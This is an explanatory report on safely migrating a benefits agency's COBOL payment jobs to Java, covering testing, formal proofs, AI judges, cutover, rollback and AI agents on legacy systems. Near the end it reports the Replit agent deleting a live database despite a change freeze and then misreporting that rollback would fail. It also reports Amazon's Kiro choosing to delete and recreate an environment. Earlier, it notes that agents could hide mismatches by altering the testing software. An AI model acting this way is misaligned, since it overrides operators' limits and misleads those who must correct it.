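The comparison detected missing elements well but often failed to detect slight calculation errors. For a benefits agency, these calculation defects are the more likely cause of a silent error. Ferenczi and colleagues say the comparison missed rounding defects because the inputs rarely included values where rounding makes a difference. Of the 32 undetected defects they examined, 6 had no effect, and the other 26 could be detected only with inputs that none of the relevant tests contained.

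The study has other limits. It covers only runs that finished successfully, so nobody knows whether the two versions fail in the same way. The COBOL version ran on an ordinary workstation using GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, and might have behaved differently on a mainframe. The company keeps the code confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the work. But few vendors publish a table like the one above, and any buyer could ask for one.

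The benefits agency can run the same experiment on its supplement job. An engineer who did not write the tests would plant 50 or 100 defects in copies of the Java code, including several in the rounding, and count how many the tests detect. If the tests miss a rounding defect, the agency adds payments such as $1,237.20 and $1,238.00 and tries again. Once written, the tests are quick to repeat. At American Express, running all 849 cases on both versions took about 12 minutes.

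### Parallel runs and the rule of three

In a parallel run, the new system processes each night's real inputs, but its payment file goes to a comparison program instead of the bank. Ferenczi and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that organisations often have to run both systems under strict evaluation before they trust the new one with live work. A parallel run can expose faults that a replay on a test machine would miss, such as a job that finishes too late or an exit code that stops the scheduler.

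Each morning, staff group the mismatches by cause, because a single fault can produce 100,000 of them. They also have to decide whether to reset the new system's data every night to match the old system's. If they reset it, one night's error cannot cause more mismatches the next night. If they don't, they can see errors that build up, such as a running total that drifts by a cent a day. Doing both for a while is worthwhile.

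Suppose a parallel run produces no mismatches at all. The agency can calculate how much this proves. Let p be the proportion of payments on which the two versions would disagree, and suppose the agency compares n payments drawn at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of matching, so the chance that all of them match is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

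(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n random cases show no mismatch, the agency can be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below about 3/n.

For one month of 10 million payments, the limit 3/n is three payments in ten million. If the true error rate were higher, an error-free month would happen less than one time in twenty. For the supplement job alone, with 200,000 claimants, the limit is 0.0015%, or about three people. A test of this size would almost certainly catch an error that affects one payment in 10,000.

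The bound holds only if nobody has changed the program since the test. If the programmers find one mismatch in the month's payments and fix it, rerunning the same month will probably give a clean result, but they have now adjusted the program to fit those payments. They need a fresh month of payments before they can use the rule again.

Random sampling matters even more, because the rule applies only to the population that the cases came from. A parallel run in March contains no cases of the annual rate update, so n = 0 and the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^0, which equals 1 whatever p is. A Java program that got the rate update wrong for every claimant would therefore pass the March test.

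Rare rules have nearly the same problem. If the widows' exception affects a dozen claims a year, the March run will contain about one of them. A single match is compatible with a mismatch rate of up to 95%, because even at that rate one claim would match 5% of the time. A second month doesn't double the evidence for common rules either, because most of the same people claim again in the same circumstances. The same calculation can't be used for the 849 American Express cases. It would put the mismatch rate below 0.35%, but the cases weren't a random sample, because agents had built them to reach particular branches.

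The agency can test the update before it takes effect because the old program still works. The team can copy all the claims, set the date on both systems to the day of the update, and compare the new rates for everyone. It should repeat this with several percentages. A 1% increase on a whole-dollar payment never produces a fraction of a cent, so a test at that rate would miss a rounding fault on all such payments, while a test at 1.25% would reveal it on many of them.

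### Searching for inputs that reveal a difference

A rehearsal still uses only existing claims. Symbolic execution finds revealing inputs by analyzing the program itself. It runs the code with unknowns in place of real values. At a condition such as "age is at least 80", it follows both branches and records which ages lead to each. A solver then produces a concrete input for every path, and running the old program on those inputs gives the expected outputs.

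In *SEDCoT*, Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 319 COBOL programs that language models had translated into C. They knew of no free symbolic execution tool for COBOL, so they used GnuCOBOL to convert each program into C that people find almost unreadable, then ran the symbolic execution tool KLEE on that code. When a translation failed a test, a model tried to repair it. They then scored the repaired translations on 500 separate tests per program.

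Translations repaired with KLEE's tests passed 59% to 66% of the separate tests, depending on the model, compared with 49% to 55% for translations repaired with tests the models suggested. The models' tests covered slightly more of the code, about 52% of branches against KLEE's 47%, so KLEE's advantage came from the values its tests used. The models tended to suggest ordinary inputs, while KLEE produced more of the unusual ones that break a program.

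The gap may be narrower in practice because many of the 500 scoring tests contained scrambled spacing or non-printing characters, which favour KLEE. The programs were also tiny, with a median of 32 lines, the models were old ones such as GPT-4o mini, and no translation passed all 500 tests.

Entin and colleagues also used delta debugging, which repeatedly shortens a failing input for as long as it still causes the failure. One of their COBOL programs asks for two pieces of text and prints a word if they are equal. It prints the word even when the user enters nothing, because COBOL has already filled both fields with the same starting value, and a C translation may not do that. This cause is hard to find from a long failing input, but easy to trace once the input has been reduced to nothing, because only the starting values are left to compare. With the full method, adding this step raised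 the final pass rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

The number of paths limits how far symbolic execution can go. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has more than a million paths, and loops add more. For this reason, Ferenczi and colleagues consider symbolic execution unworkable for very large programs. Their agents could instead start from a target paragraph and work backwards, one paragraph at a time, to the inputs that lead to it. The supplement job is small enough for the agency to try symbolic execution on its eligibility rules.

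### Proving that two programs agree

Even a test for every branch can miss a translation error. *IRONPROOF* shows this with a simplified tax program. The COBOL taxes the whole income at 12% for incomes up to and including 47,150, 22% up to 100,525, 24% up to 191,950, and 32% above that. In the Python translation, which the author wrote by hand to show the error, each "less than or equal to" has become "less than", so the two programs give different results only for incomes exactly at one of the three thresholds. Tests that use other incomes can cover every branch and still miss the error.

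Tests with incomes of 30,000, 75,000 and 150,000 all pass. A test with 300,000 would pass too, and the four together would run every branch without revealing the error. The two programs differ only when the income is exactly on a boundary. At 191,950, the COBOL charges 24%, or 46,068. The Python uses < instead of <=, so it applies the top rate of 32% and charges 61,424, which is 15,356 more.

A solver can find the error without anyone guessing which inputs to test. The tool turns both programs into formulas with the income as an unknown, and the solver searches for an income at which their results differ. Here it returned 191,950. If the solver establishes that no such income exists, it proves that the programs agree for every income in the range, which testing a sample of incomes cannot do.

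This makes proof the strongest method in principle, but the results in *IRONPROOF* show that it can so far handle little real COBOL. In 1,563 of 2,345 programs, the tool found no output that it could turn into a formula, mostly because the programs read files, used databases or contained loops. It proved 606 of the remaining 782 equivalent, or 77.5%. The rate was 92.3% for programs that the paper's author, Dominik Blain, had generated or written, and 52.6% for those by other people. Blain declares a financial interest in the tool.

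Most of the proofs also establish no more than running both versions once would, because 540 of the 606 programs take no input and so do the same thing every time. Only 14 proofs cover an input that affects a proved output, as income does in the tax example. On two public collections of business programs, the tool could not model any program from start to finish, and it modeled only 1 of 712 paragraphs.

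The most serious problem appeared when Blain checked an earlier version's proofs by running the programs. In August 2026, he ran 49 independently written programs that the tool had proved equivalent to their Python translations, using GnuCOBOL for the originals. In 24 of them, the COBOL and the Python disagreed on at least one value that the proof covered.

The main cause was truncation, which the solver ignores because it treats every number as exact and unlimited. For the agency's payment of $1,237.20, both formulas would give 15.465, but the COBOL stores $15.46. The solver would correctly prove that the formulas match, but it would not detect the difference in the payment. The solver would miss the same rounding faults as the American Express tests, though for a different reason.

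The second cause, found in 13 of the 49 programs, was that the startup code in the Python file called an empty function. The proof agreed with the real COBOL, but the Python file did not, because the code the solver had checked never ran. Blain has since changed the tool but has not repeated the comparison, so the current failure rate is unknown. The 49 were also the simplest of the proved programs, since he could test only those that ran on their own without outside input.

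Solvers are still useful for finding faults. In April 2026, the tool checked Claude Opus 4.7's translations of 94 programs that other people had written, and the solver produced a specific input or state that showed an error in 30 of the translations. An engineer can confirm each case by running it through the real COBOL. The agency could use a solver on the supplement's age and income limits, where the code has few loops and the boundaries matter, and then test the boundary values on both actual programs.

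### Tests and verdicts from AI models

Teams often ask the model that wrote the new code to write its tests too, but the same mistake can end up in both. If a model wrongly treats COBOL as rounding half a cent up, it will write Java that pays an increase of $15.47 on $1,237.20, and then a test that checks for $15.47. The test will pass, and every further test from the same model may pass for the same reason.

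Asking the model for several versions and checking that they agree helps only a little. Mughal and Bilal treat agreement among programs from one model as weaker evidence than agreement with an independently developed program. They suggest asking what evidence a person could cite to defend a verdict. For the $15.47 test, the only evidence is the model's answer, but a test whose expected result came from the COBOL has a record of what the old system paid.

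A model can safely suggest test inputs as long as the old program supplies the expected outputs. A poor suggestion may use a few seconds of computer time, but it can't make a wrong payment count as correct. In *SEDCoT*, the old program supplies the expected outputs even for the tests that the models proposed.

The comparison software needs protection as well. At American Express, agents proposed repairs to both the Java and the testing software. Of 69 lasting repairs, 8 were to the testing software. One of the paper's authors reviewed such changes and accepted them only after every test had passed again. Without that rule, an agent told to remove a mismatch could hide it by rounding both amounts to the nearest dollar.

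Some teams also have a model judge the translation directly. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM evaluates its own translation product, which translates one COBOL paragraph at a time. Conventional software checks whether the Java can be parsed, uses the same variables as the COBOL, and makes the same calls to databases and transaction software. A language model then reads both versions and gives a score from 1 to 7, with reasons, based on how much work a developer would need to do to correct the translation.

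To show how these parts work together, the team planted three faults in one translated paragraph. The Java read a customer number incorrectly, caught the wrong type of error, and used the wrong setting when it shut down after a failure. The conventional checks found the first and third faults. The judge found only the second. It also reported a problem that didn't exist and specifically marked the faulty shutdown command as correct. It scored the translation 5, which means mostly accurate with minor errors, although the first fault alone would have prevented the code from compiling.

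IBM chose this single example to illustrate its method, and the model dates from 2025 or earlier, so it does not give an error rate for AI judges. It does show why IBM uses the two kinds of check together. Froimovich and colleagues report that the combination greatly reduced the need for human experts in the evaluation. But IBM's system is meant to compare versions of a translator and find its weak points. A benefits agency has to decide whether one particular program can be used to pay people, and an AI judge that approves a faulty command is a poor oracle for that decision.

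Running the translated code had been the least useful check for IBM so far, because its translator could not yet produce whole programs without errors. Good scores on single paragraphs can therefore be misleading. If each paragraph independently has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-paragraph program has only a 35% chance of being entirely right. The agency could still use a judge's scores to choose which paragraphs its two experts read first, and use the comparison with the COBOL to decide on the supplement job.

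## Switching over and keeping a way back

Suppose the Java version of the heating supplement job has matched the COBOL version on a year of recorded claims, a rehearsal of the annual rate update and a month of parallel running. The agency has not yet used the Java results to pay anyone. At cutover it starts sending them to the bank, and any fault the tests missed will affect claimants' payments.

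The agency therefore needs a way to return to the old system. Reinstalling the old program is usually easy, and most of the difficulty is with the data. Suppose the agency moved the entire benefits system to Java one Friday and discovered a serious fault a week later. During that week, claimants reported new addresses, new bank accounts and deaths, and those records would exist only in the new system. If staff restarted the COBOL program with the previous Friday's data, it would send money to closed accounts and to people who had died.

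### Three ways to switch

An organisation can switch everything at once, move one region or customer group at a time, or move one function at a time. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the British bank TSB's failed 2018 switch, called a single switch the "fastest, cheapest and least complex way to proceed", according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*. For a single switch, engineers close the old system for a weekend, copy and check the data, and open the new system. Only one system holds live data, so nobody has to keep two systems synchronised. But a hidden fault can affect every customer at once. Going back is simple until the new system opens, because the old data is still complete. After that, each new record makes going back harder.

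Moving one group at a time limits how many people a fault can harm. IBM, which TSB brought in after its own migration failed, described an earlier bank project that worked this way. The team ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed what had gone wrong. It then opened the new system to project members, staff and selected customers before everyone else.

With this method, each customer's record must belong to one system, and every program must be able to look up which one. The groups also have to take account of links between records. If the benefits agency divided people by claimant number, a husband might move to the new system while his wife stayed on the old one, although each one's benefit depends on the other's income. The agency would have to move households together or copy incomes between the systems every night. A rollback affects only the groups that have moved, and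 for a small group, staff could re-enter a week of changes by hand.

To move one function at a time, engineers put a routing layer in front of both systems. This software passes every request to whichever system currently handles that kind of work. The agency could move address changes first, then eligibility checks, then payments, while staff kept using the same screens. An engineer can send a function back to the old system by changing one routing rule, which is enough if the function only looks things up or calculates.

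A function that stores data is harder to switch back to the old system. If the Java system records new addresses while the COBOL system still prints letters, each address must reach the old database before the next print run. Copying in both directions creates conflicts, for example when a claimant changes a bank account in the new system and a clerk changes it in the old one on the same day. It is safer to let only one system change each field and have the other receive copies. The routing layer also needs testing, because a fault in it could block access to both systems.

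### How long a rollback stays possible

With any of these methods, an organisation can keep the old system up to date after cutover. It is better to send the old system the original inputs, such as a reported change of income, than the new system's results, which would copy any mistakes into the old data. The old programs then process the inputs themselves, which keeps their records ready for use.

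Rolling back to the old system works only as long as it can handle everything the new one accepts. Suppose the agency has corrected the three-digit field in the Java system but not in the COBOL. A rollback would cut a weekly payment of $1,012.50 to $12.50 again. The COBOL system also couldn't handle a new benefit that exists only in the Java system. A rollback becomes impossible once the vendor contract ends or somebody removes the mainframe. Even when it is possible, it can't recover money already paid to claimants.

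### Knight Capital, 2012

In August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software update. AI played no part in it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, described the sequence of events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counting step elsewhere in the router and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders without limit.

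In July 2012, Knight installed code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg in the same update, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this precaution probably didn't expose the mistake, because the trading programme didn't begin until 1 August.

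From about 8 a.m. that day, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

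Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Anyone who restores an old program also has to restore or block the data it reads.

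The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. Staff had to watch a monitoring screen that gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

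Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders for different reasons. It later paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013), and neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The later loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had grown evenly, an automatic stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

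### TSB, 2018

TSB's failure, which did not involve AI either, began with a deadline. The bank had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still used Lloyds' computer systems for its 5.2 million customers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform, which Sabadell's subsidiary SABIS would build and run. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British bank regulator, TSB planned backwards from a target of the end of 2017. When it fell behind, it announced a new date before finishing the new plan. The new schedule allowed a four-month delay, although some of the work was as much as seven months late, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

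TSB moved some functions early, including cash machines and its mobile app, but moved most customer data in one weekend. TSB told Parliament that the migration was phased, while the PRA calls it predominantly a single event. TSB chose this approach because a staged move would have cost more, because it believed Lloyds would resist one, and because customers with accounts on both platforms could not have seen them all in one place. Slaughter and May, whose review TSB had commissioned, found that nobody gave the board a full range of alternatives.

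Some of the functions that moved early had already recovered slowly from faults or missed agreed service levels, but TSB expected the platform to mature before the main switch. According to TSB (2019), the bank also completed nine successful rehearsals and early transitions, and more than 1,600 employees took part in a pilot. That is about 0.03% of the number of customers, so TSB could learn little from the pilot about how the platform would cope with all of them.

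The platform ran in two data centres that were supposed to share the load and cover for each other. TSB had planned to test both together, but one was already supporting live services, and in the weeks before the switch TSB agreed to test only one. Its IT staff treated this as a purely technical decision and did not refer it to the committee responsible. The two centres' settings turned out to differ in places where the specification required them to match. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks treat customers, the full test would probably have found the fault behind many of the online failures. Tech Monitor reports that TSB also lowered the target load for internet banking after the platform failed to reach the original one.

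On 10 April 2018, TSB's board approved a formal notice to leave Lloyds' systems. Testing finished on 17 April, and the board considered a 972-page readiness memo the next day. By then, TSB had given up its right to stay on Lloyds' systems in the long term. After the data moved, there was only a very short time to stop Lloyds from disabling the old platform, so rollback was essentially impossible.

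The parties also disagreed about how many defects remained. Slaughter and May counted 4,424 open when the new system started. TSB counted 4,396 but said that only 98 concerned the migration, and the law firm objected that TSB had left out major categories. A rule such as "fewer than 100 open defects" would have been useless without agreement on which defects to count.

TSB switched systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. It says it transferred every account "to the penny", so a comparison of balances would have found nothing wrong. But up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for weeks. Many phoned or visited a branch instead, which overloaded those services too. Fraud attacks peaked at 70 times the usual level. TSB's incident guides covered only the first 48 hours, and the bank didn't return to normal operation until 10 December.

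By April 2019, TSB had received 225,492 complaints about the migration and paid £32.7 million in redress. BBC News puts the total cost at £330 million, while Tech Monitor puts it at £366 million. In December 2022, the FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million after a 30% discount for settling.

The PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 under the rules on senior managers' personal responsibility (*Final Notice*, 2023). Abarca had told the board that SABIS was ready, relying on a letter from SABIS that cited confirmations from its suppliers. Some of these statements described work the companies expected to complete rather than work they had completed. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically.

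### What AI could improve and what it could worsen

AI might help find old code that can still run. Knight's engineers, though, knew about Power Peg and intended to delete it, but they didn't know that one server still had it or that it could no longer stop sending orders. A parser could have shown that the flag led to Power Peg, and a language model given the function might have detected that nothing in it would end the orders. This information would have been useful before anyone chose to reuse the flag.

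An ordinary program that compares files would have been enough to find the missed server. AI would be more useful for TSB's data centres, because two large installations have many legitimate differences, such as network addresses. A model could sort the suspicious differences from the rest. Ordinary software should still produce the complete list, since Smyth and colleagues found that agents often skip files.

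AI could also make cutover more dangerous by making it easy to put many changes into one release. Suppose each change has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious fault that testing misses, independently of the others. A release with 20 changes has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such fault (1 − 0.995^20). With 200 changes, the chance is about 63%, and the team has ten times as many possible causes to investigate while payments are going wrong. An agency can avoid this by keeping its releases small, even when a model could write much larger ones.

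The people on duty may also understand each change less well. Knight's staff made their failure worse by misjudging what their own code would do. TSB had accepted the new platform without full design documents, which the FCA says risked hampering its response to incidents. A team that approves thousands of lines of generated Java without studying them could be in a similar position. A model might help explain the code during an incident, but somebody must judge whether the explanation is right before acting on it. No one seems to have measured which of these effects is larger. AI would also have done little about TSB's deadline or the testing decision that never reached the right committee.

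### A cutover plan for the heating supplement

The benefits agency can move its supplement job to Java one group of households at a time. Suppose it pays 200,000 claimants a month, about 10,000 on each of 20 nights. The Java version pays 2,000 of them in September, 20,000 in October and all of them from November. The COBOL job keeps processing every claim on its own copy of the records, but the agency sends the bank the COBOL results only for claimants who haven't moved. If the Java version has a fault, the agency can pay the amounts that the COBOL job has already calculated.

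Staff need to agree on numerical limits for the stop conditions before the first group moves. The limits here suit this invented job, and another system would need its own.

| When | What staff measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Before each group moves | Program files and settings on every machine | Any difference has no written explanation |
| Before each group moves | A run of 30,000 claims on the complete live setup | It finishes after 1 a.m. |
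| Before each group moves | Open faults, counted by someone outside the project | Any of them could change a payment |
| Before each group moves | Two timed rehearsals of the return to COBOL | Either takes more than two hours |
| Every night | Payments compared with claims | One payment is missing or duplicated |
| Every night | Unexplained differences from the COBOL amounts | There are ten, or 1% of the night's Java payments if that is fewer |
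| Every night | Completion of the comparison | It is unfinished at 4 a.m. |
| Every night | Error messages that never appeared in the parallel run | Nobody can explain one by 6 a.m. |

If a check fails before a group moves, the agency postpones the move. If a nightly check fails, the agency pays everyone the amounts calculated by the COBOL system that night. If a payment is missing or duplicated, software should hold the file automatically, because Knight's experience shows how little time people may have to react.

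After a single unexplained mismatch, the claimant gets the COBOL amount and staff investigate in the morning, but the agency does not need to return everyone to COBOL. The nightly limit alone would miss a rare fault, though. If the Java version gets one claim in 10,000 wrong, staff will see about one mismatch a night and almost never ten. The agency should therefore also return everyone to COBOL after three unexplained mismatches in a month, and keep them there until it has found the cause.

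The payments manager on duty, or a named deputy, can stop the switchover without asking permission. The manager doesn't have to understand COBOL, because the conditions for stopping are numerical. The project manager should not have this power, since stopping would delay the project. Only the head of the agency can approve a restart, after reading a written explanation of the fault.

The **time needed to restore payments** determines how late the duty manager can decide whether to switch back. Suppose the comparison normally finishes at 2 a.m. and the payment file goes to the bank at 8 a.m. Replacing the Java amounts takes 30 minutes, rebuilding the file takes an hour and checking it takes another 30 minutes, so the manager can wait until 6 a.m. If the COBOL job had not already run, staff would also need an hour to restore its data and three hours to run it, so the manager would have to decide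 at 2 a.m., as soon as the comparison finished.

The main payment run would be harder to restore. It pays 500,000 people a night and changes the claimant file, which other jobs read. If restoring it took nine hours, the agency could not finish between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m., so it would have to run both versions every night, as with the supplement, or pay people a day late.

The deadline for going back should fall after the next annual rate update, because until then the agency has only rehearsed that update. If rates change on 1 April, a 30 April deadline allows one full month of payments at the new rates. The two experts must update the COBOL as well, or its amounts will be wrong from 1 April. If nobody has signed the decision to retire the old job by the deadline, the job keeps running. Keeping it running costs little while the rest of the benefits system still needs the mainframe. For the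 final group of programs, the agency would have to pay for the whole mainframe until the deadline, and it should not give notice on the mainframe contract before then.

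## Letting AI agents change or operate live systems

While the benefits agency replaces its supplement job, the rest of its COBOL still has to run every night. So far, the agency has let an AI agent advise on stopped jobs but not restart them. Writing for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, De Pommerol, Maggoo and colleagues argue for going further in *AI for legacy IT redefines how systems are run, not replaced*. They propose agents that resolve incidents, manage releases and run batch operations on old systems, while engineers supervise and approve high-risk actions. Whether that is safe depends at least as much on the old system as on the model.

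### How an agent reaches an old system

Clerks at the agency work with text screens that once ran on dedicated terminals. An agent can use these screens as a clerk does, by reading the characters and sending keystrokes through a terminal emulator, a program that imitates the old terminal on an ordinary computer. Newer models make this easier. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to operate applications through their screens, so that developers don't have to build a separate interface for each application. The old program still checks every entry, and will reject a future birth date whether a clerk or an agent types it. But the screens were designed for trained users, and the same key might save a claim on one screen and discard it on another.

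An agent can also run scripts. On a mainframe, a few lines of job control language can start a job that changes every claim in the system.

With direct database access, the agent skips the screens and the programs behind them. This is convenient for reading data but dangerous for writing it, because many of the rules are in the COBOL programs, not the database. Suppose a clerk enters a death on the usual screen, and the program also recalculates the widow's benefit. An agent that wrote the date of death straight into the table would leave her benefit unchanged.

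Finally, engineers can put a new interface, or API, in front of the old system. The US Department of Commerce, which doesn't always have the money or expertise to modernise older systems, does this to connect existing data sources to USAi, a government AI service, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Its staff use the connection to look up information and run queries. The benefits agency could build an interface with two operations, one that shows a job's status and one that resumes a job from where it stopped. That takes more work than giving the agent a login, but an agent with only this interface cannot restart a job from the beginning.

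### Why old systems are poorly prepared

The people who designed the benefits system expected its users to be trained, trusted and fairly slow. A clerk who misunderstands a rule might get 60 claims wrong in a day before a colleague notices, while an agent with the same login could get that many wrong in a minute.

Permissions are often too coarse to prevent this. Mainframe security software can restrict access to a single file, but somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Suppose that in 1995 the agency gave all its operators a single role that lets them restart any job. An agent with that role can restart the payment run as well as the job that prints address labels.

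Shared accounts make mistakes hard to trace. If every batch job runs under one account whose password appears in dozens of scripts, the log shows that the account changed a record but not whether an employee, a scheduled job or an agent was using it. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that American banks are studying the related problem of how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials.

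Many old programs also lock a record while someone is changing it, so clerks know to close their screens before the nightly payment run. An agent that opens 200 claims and then loses its connection may leave all 200 locked, and the payment run will stop at the first one.

The scheduler can start other jobs whenever one job ends or a file appears, and often nobody has documented all of them. Suppose a job from 1998 adds up what each claimant has received and reduces the next payment if the total is too high. An agent that read only the payment program would not find that job.

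### One wrong restart, step by step

At 1:10 a.m. the payment run stops after writing 250,000 of the night's 500,000 payments, because its output file has run out of disk space. The agent has the operators' role, and the agency has not yet added any of the protections that could make using an agent acceptable.

| Time | What happens | What would have stopped the error here |
|---|---|---|
| 1:11 | The agent reads the alert and correctly infers that the disk space ran out | Read-only access, with a phone call to an operator |
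| 1:13 | It adds disk space | Nothing needed: this step is right and easy to undo |
| 1:14 | It resubmits the job without the setting that tells it where to resume | A list of safe restarts, or an interface that can only resume |
| 1:15 to 3:40 | The job adds 500,000 payments to a file that already holds 250,000 | Payment software that rejects a second payment for the same period |
| 3:41 | The job ends normally, and the scheduler sends the file to the bank | A count of payments against claimants due, or a hold on the file |
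| 3:42 | The agent sees a normal ending and closes the incident | Too late: the bank has the file |
| Next night | The 1998 job cuts the next payment of 250,000 people | A hold on all jobs that read the payment totals |

The average payment is about $1,237, so the agency has overpaid by about $309 million. When staff ask the bank to recover the money, the 1998 job is already taking it back from the same people, so some claimants may have it taken back twice.

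The agent diagnosed the fault correctly. It may even have had good grounds for restarting the payment run from the beginning, if most other jobs in the log restart safely that way. Requiring approval would have helped only if the person on duty knew that this job must resume from where it stopped. Otherwise, a request at 1:14 a.m. to restart the run after a disk error would have looked reasonable.

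Only someone who understands each job can write the list of safe restarts. Checking the number of payments doesn't require that knowledge, because a file of 750,000 payments for 500,000 people is wrong whatever the cause. An agency with few experts left should therefore build this check first, which would also catch the same mistake made by a tired operator.

### The Replit and Amazon incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the company Replit that builds applications from plain-English instructions. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025), citing his posts, reports that the agent then told him a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data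 himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he promised a refund and a postmortem. He also announced separate databases for development and live use, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, while the published application uses the live one.

After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored instructions. These messages are poor evidence of the cause, because the model generated them in response to Lemkin's questions and had also been wrong about the rollback. Investigators therefore need records that the agent cannot write.

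Lemkin's application was new, so the incident is not evidence of how agents handle COBOL. But his freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the live database still accepted the agent's commands. An agency that wrote "never restart the payment run" in an agent's instructions would have the same weak protection. Replit's remedy is harder to copy, because the agency would need a second working version of a system it barely understands.

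The facts of the Amazon case are less settled. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change.

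Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It called the report of a second outage at AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder also cites Amazon as saying the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service.

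Both explanations of the December event can be true. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent may still have chosen a drastic remedy. Amazon is right that people make such mistakes too, including on older systems. In 2023, contract workers accidentally deleted files from the system that warns American pilots of hazards, and flights stopped nationwide (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*).

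Cost Explorer is a cloud service, not a legacy system. Deleting and recreating a cloud environment can be a sensible repair because engineers often keep scripts that rebuild everything. The benefits system has no complete set of instructions for rebuilding it. If some of its settings exist only on the running machine, an agent that tried the same repair could destroy them permanently.

### The outages of November 2026

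AI agents were not operating the older systems involved in the best-documented failures of 2026. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. By 7 p.m., airlines had delayed more than 10,000 flights and cancelled 4,000. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) attributes the failure to old technology. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a reboot and a crash. The agency had recently begun to introduce an AI-assisted tool called SMART, but *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials found the fault in ageing equipment. The tool's supplier also denied any connection.

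AI contributed indirectly to other failures the following week. Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency all had outages. According to Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly installed security patches. Technical teams were rushing to close flaws that AI models had found. In *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, Tangermann (2026) quotes the Homeland Security secretary on new technology going "on top of really old computer systems". The article's headline overstates AI's part, because people approved and installed the patches.

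Even the link between patches and outages is uncertain for individual banks. HeadTopics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026) reports that a federal bank regulator called the JPMorgan outage an isolated incident and planned to examine it closely. If patching did cause the outages, old systems cope badly with many quick changes, whether people or AI agents make them. An agent with permission to make changes could easily add more.

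### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

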